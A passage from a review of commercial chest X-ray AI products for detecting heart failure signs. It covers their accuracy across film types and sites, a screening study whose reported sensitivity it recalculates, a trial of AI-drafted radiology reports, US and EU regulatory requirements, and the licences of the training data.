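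Vendor B's sensitivity for effusion fell from 72% on PA films to 45% on bedside AP films, while vendor A's was similar on both, at 86% and 83%. Intensive-care units rely on bedside films, so vendor B would miss more than half of the visible effusions in patients for whom the finding can be urgent. But on PA films, vendor B was more accurate overall than vendor A because it gave fewer false alarms. The company names are confidential, so hospitals cannot use these results to choose between the two products.

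In São Paulo, only 1.4% of patients had an effusion. If the error rates there were the same as in Ankara, about 7% of vendor A's positive results and 12% of vendor B's would be correct, compared with 68% and 78% in Ankara. Outpatients probably have clearer films than patients who need a CT scan, so the actual percentages might be somewhat higher.

Patients with heart failure may be particularly difficult for these products because the condition often produces several findings at once. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Plesner and colleagues in which commercial programs had lower specificity on films with several findings than on films with one. The Ankara study did not test for an enlarged heart, and it gives no separate result for edema because it merged edema with collapsed lung and other white areas into a single category.

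### Inviting flagged outpatients for heart tests

Celik, Surmeli and colleagues (2023), in *The diagnostic value of chest X‐ray scanning*, tested whether patients flagged by qXR, another Qure.ai product, actually had heart failure. They ran it on the chest X-rays of 10,100 outpatients over 45 at Mersin University's hospital in Turkey. They excluded people with known heart failure and anyone attending the heart clinics.

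The program flagged 183 patients (1.8%) for having a cardiothoracic ratio above 0.5 and fluid on both sides of the chest. Of these, 106 agreed to come in for a physical examination, a blood test for heart strain and an echocardiogram, and 82 of the 106 had heart failure. The team also tested 106 randomly selected patients whom the program had not flagged, and 9 of them had heart failure.

Celik and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 90% from these 212 people. That figure is misleading because half of the people tested had been flagged, compared with 1.8% of all the patients. The second column below corrects for this by scaling the flagged and unflagged groups, each of 106 people, up to their real sizes.

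| | The 212 people tested | Estimate for all 10,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, flagged | 82 | 142 |
| Heart failure, not flagged | 9 | 842 |
| No heart failure, flagged | 24 | 41 |
| No heart failure, not flagged | 97 | 9,075 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 14% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 77% |

The estimate of 14% is rough because it depends on only nine cases among the unflagged patients. Allowing for chance in that number gives a range of about 9% to 24%, which is still far below 90%. People with symptoms may also have been more willing to come in, which would make heart failure look more common than it was.

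The program was still an efficient way to find new cases. Finding each case took about 1.3 echocardiograms among flagged patients and about 12 among the others. A large heart with fluid on both sides is a late and fairly specific sign, which explains why the program's positive results were reliable but it missed many cases. A doctor could reasonably order an echocardiogram for a flagged patient, but should not treat an unflagged film as evidence of a healthy heart.

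Of the 82 new patients, 45 had heart failure with a preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but does not fill properly. Only 22 had a clearly reduced ejection fraction. Several of the echocardiogram-based models mainly target a low ejection fraction. A network trained to detect only that is not designed to identify the type of heart failure most of these patients had.

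The study had no comparison group whose doctors worked without the program, so it cannot show how many of the 82 would have been diagnosed soon anyway, or whether diagnosing them earlier kept anyone out of the hospital.

*Early Detection of Heart Failure with Autonomous AI-Based Model Using Chest Radiographs* (Garza-Frias, Kaviani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an index based on a program's findings in old X-rays could identify people who would be diagnosed with heart failure within a year. Several of the authors worked for Qure.ai. Of the 1,117 patients, 413 (37%) went on to receive the diagnosis. That rate is several times the one in Mersin, so a positive predictive value from this group would not apply to ordinary outpatients.

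### Drafting reports in routine care

A program can also write the first draft of the radiology report. *From Bench to Bedside* describes a prospective trial of Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model trained on MIMIC-CXR and on X-rays from 27 hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient independently. One edited the model's draft, and the other worked without it. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalized the reports.

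Drafts shortened the average writing time from 147 to 119 seconds. Experts gave the assisted reports a slightly higher quality score (4.37 against 4.11), and in 53% of cases most of the five experts preferred the assisted report. These ratings are radiologists' opinions and do not show whether the reports agreed with CT, echocardiography or patients' later outcomes.

Junior radiologists who used the drafts also diagnosed pneumonia more often than those who did not (55% of cases compared with 36%). The researchers suggest that the drafts made radiologists confident enough to change a "possible" finding to a definite one. That confidence helps only if the finding is really there, which the trial did not establish. The same effect could be risky for edema, which the researchers list among the signs that the model recognizes poorly.

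The trial could not have shown an effect on patients' health, because every patient had a report of each kind. To measure one, researchers would need to assign patients or clinics at random to assisted or unassisted reading and count new diagnoses of heart failure, hospital admissions and deaths. They should also count extra tests, because according to Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, a study by Hong and colleagues found that introducing a chest X-ray program increased referrals for CT, including scans that found nothing.

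### What US and European regulators require

US rules require evidence that a product works for the patients and equipment it is meant for, but not a separate test at each hospital that buys it. For programs that mark suspicious areas on images, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) requires the company to show that its program improves doctors' performance. The test set must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or films from different equipment, to estimate performance in each group.

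The company can meet these requirements with a reader study on old films. The FDA acknowledges that clinical conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and lists a prospective study as another option. The rule, as given in FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*, requires the product's labeling to describe the test data and name situations in which the program may fail, such as poor-quality images or certain groups of patients.

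When the FDA adopted the rule, a commenter asked it to require data from clinical use where necessary, to check that programs perform as well as they did before approval (Federal Register, 2020). The testing requirements quoted in the 2022 guidance concern evidence gathered before a product goes on sale.

For example, the FDA cleared qXR-Detect after judging it "substantially equivalent" to Chest-CAD, a product already on the market. Besides the reader study, Qure.ai tested the program alone, mostly on films from 40 US states. The AUC was 0.95 for the lining of the lungs, the category that would include effusion, and 0.891 for one labeled "Mediastinum/Hila". The summary gives no AUC for an enlarged heart. It also gives no results by hospital or type of equipment, so a hospital can't tell from it how much performance differed from place to place.

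The clearance also allows Qure.ai to retrain the program on new films, or replace part of its convolutional network with a vision transformer, without a new application. Before releasing an update to all users, Qure.ai must show that performance has not fallen in any of the six categories. A hospital that has set or checked a threshold on its own films would need to do so again after each update.

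In 2023, the FDA cleared qXR-CTR, a program that only calculates the cardiothoracic ratio on PA films. Qure.ai compared its measurements with those of three radiologists on 435 US films and found a typical error of 0.03 in the ratio. If the errors follow a bell curve, a patient whose true ratio is 0.48 has about a one in four chance of a reading above 0.50. The test did not check whether the patients had heart disease.

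In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745). The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation of the product's safety and performance, and keep it up to date with data collected after sale. These requirements go further than the US testing requirements, but neither requires the maker to test the product at every new hospital. Both products in the Ankara study had a CE mark. Vendor B's product also had FDA clearance, but it missed 55% of the visible effusions on bedside films.

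### Training data and commercial use of public collections

Companies cannot freely use some of the public X-ray collections to build products. Stanford offers CheXpert for non-commercial research only, so a company would need separate permission to train a product on it. PhysioNet's license for MIMIC-CXR limits the data to scientific research. The NIH allows any use of ChestX-ray14 if users credit the source. Imagen tested Chest-CAD on 922 examinations from the NIH collection.

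Makers differ widely in how much they disclose about their own training data.

| Product | Disclosed training data |
|---|---|
| Chest-CAD | 492,996 films of 185,114 patients from 15 US centers, for training and tuning, with age, sex and number of positive labels |
| qXR-Detect | About 2.5 million films from the US, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil |
| Vendor A in Ankara | More than 300,000 films marked by radiologists |
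| Vendor B in Ankara | About 4 million films marked by radiologists |
| ChestEye | None |

Even the Chest-CAD paper does not name the hospitals, so buyers cannot easily tell whether a published test was a true external validation.
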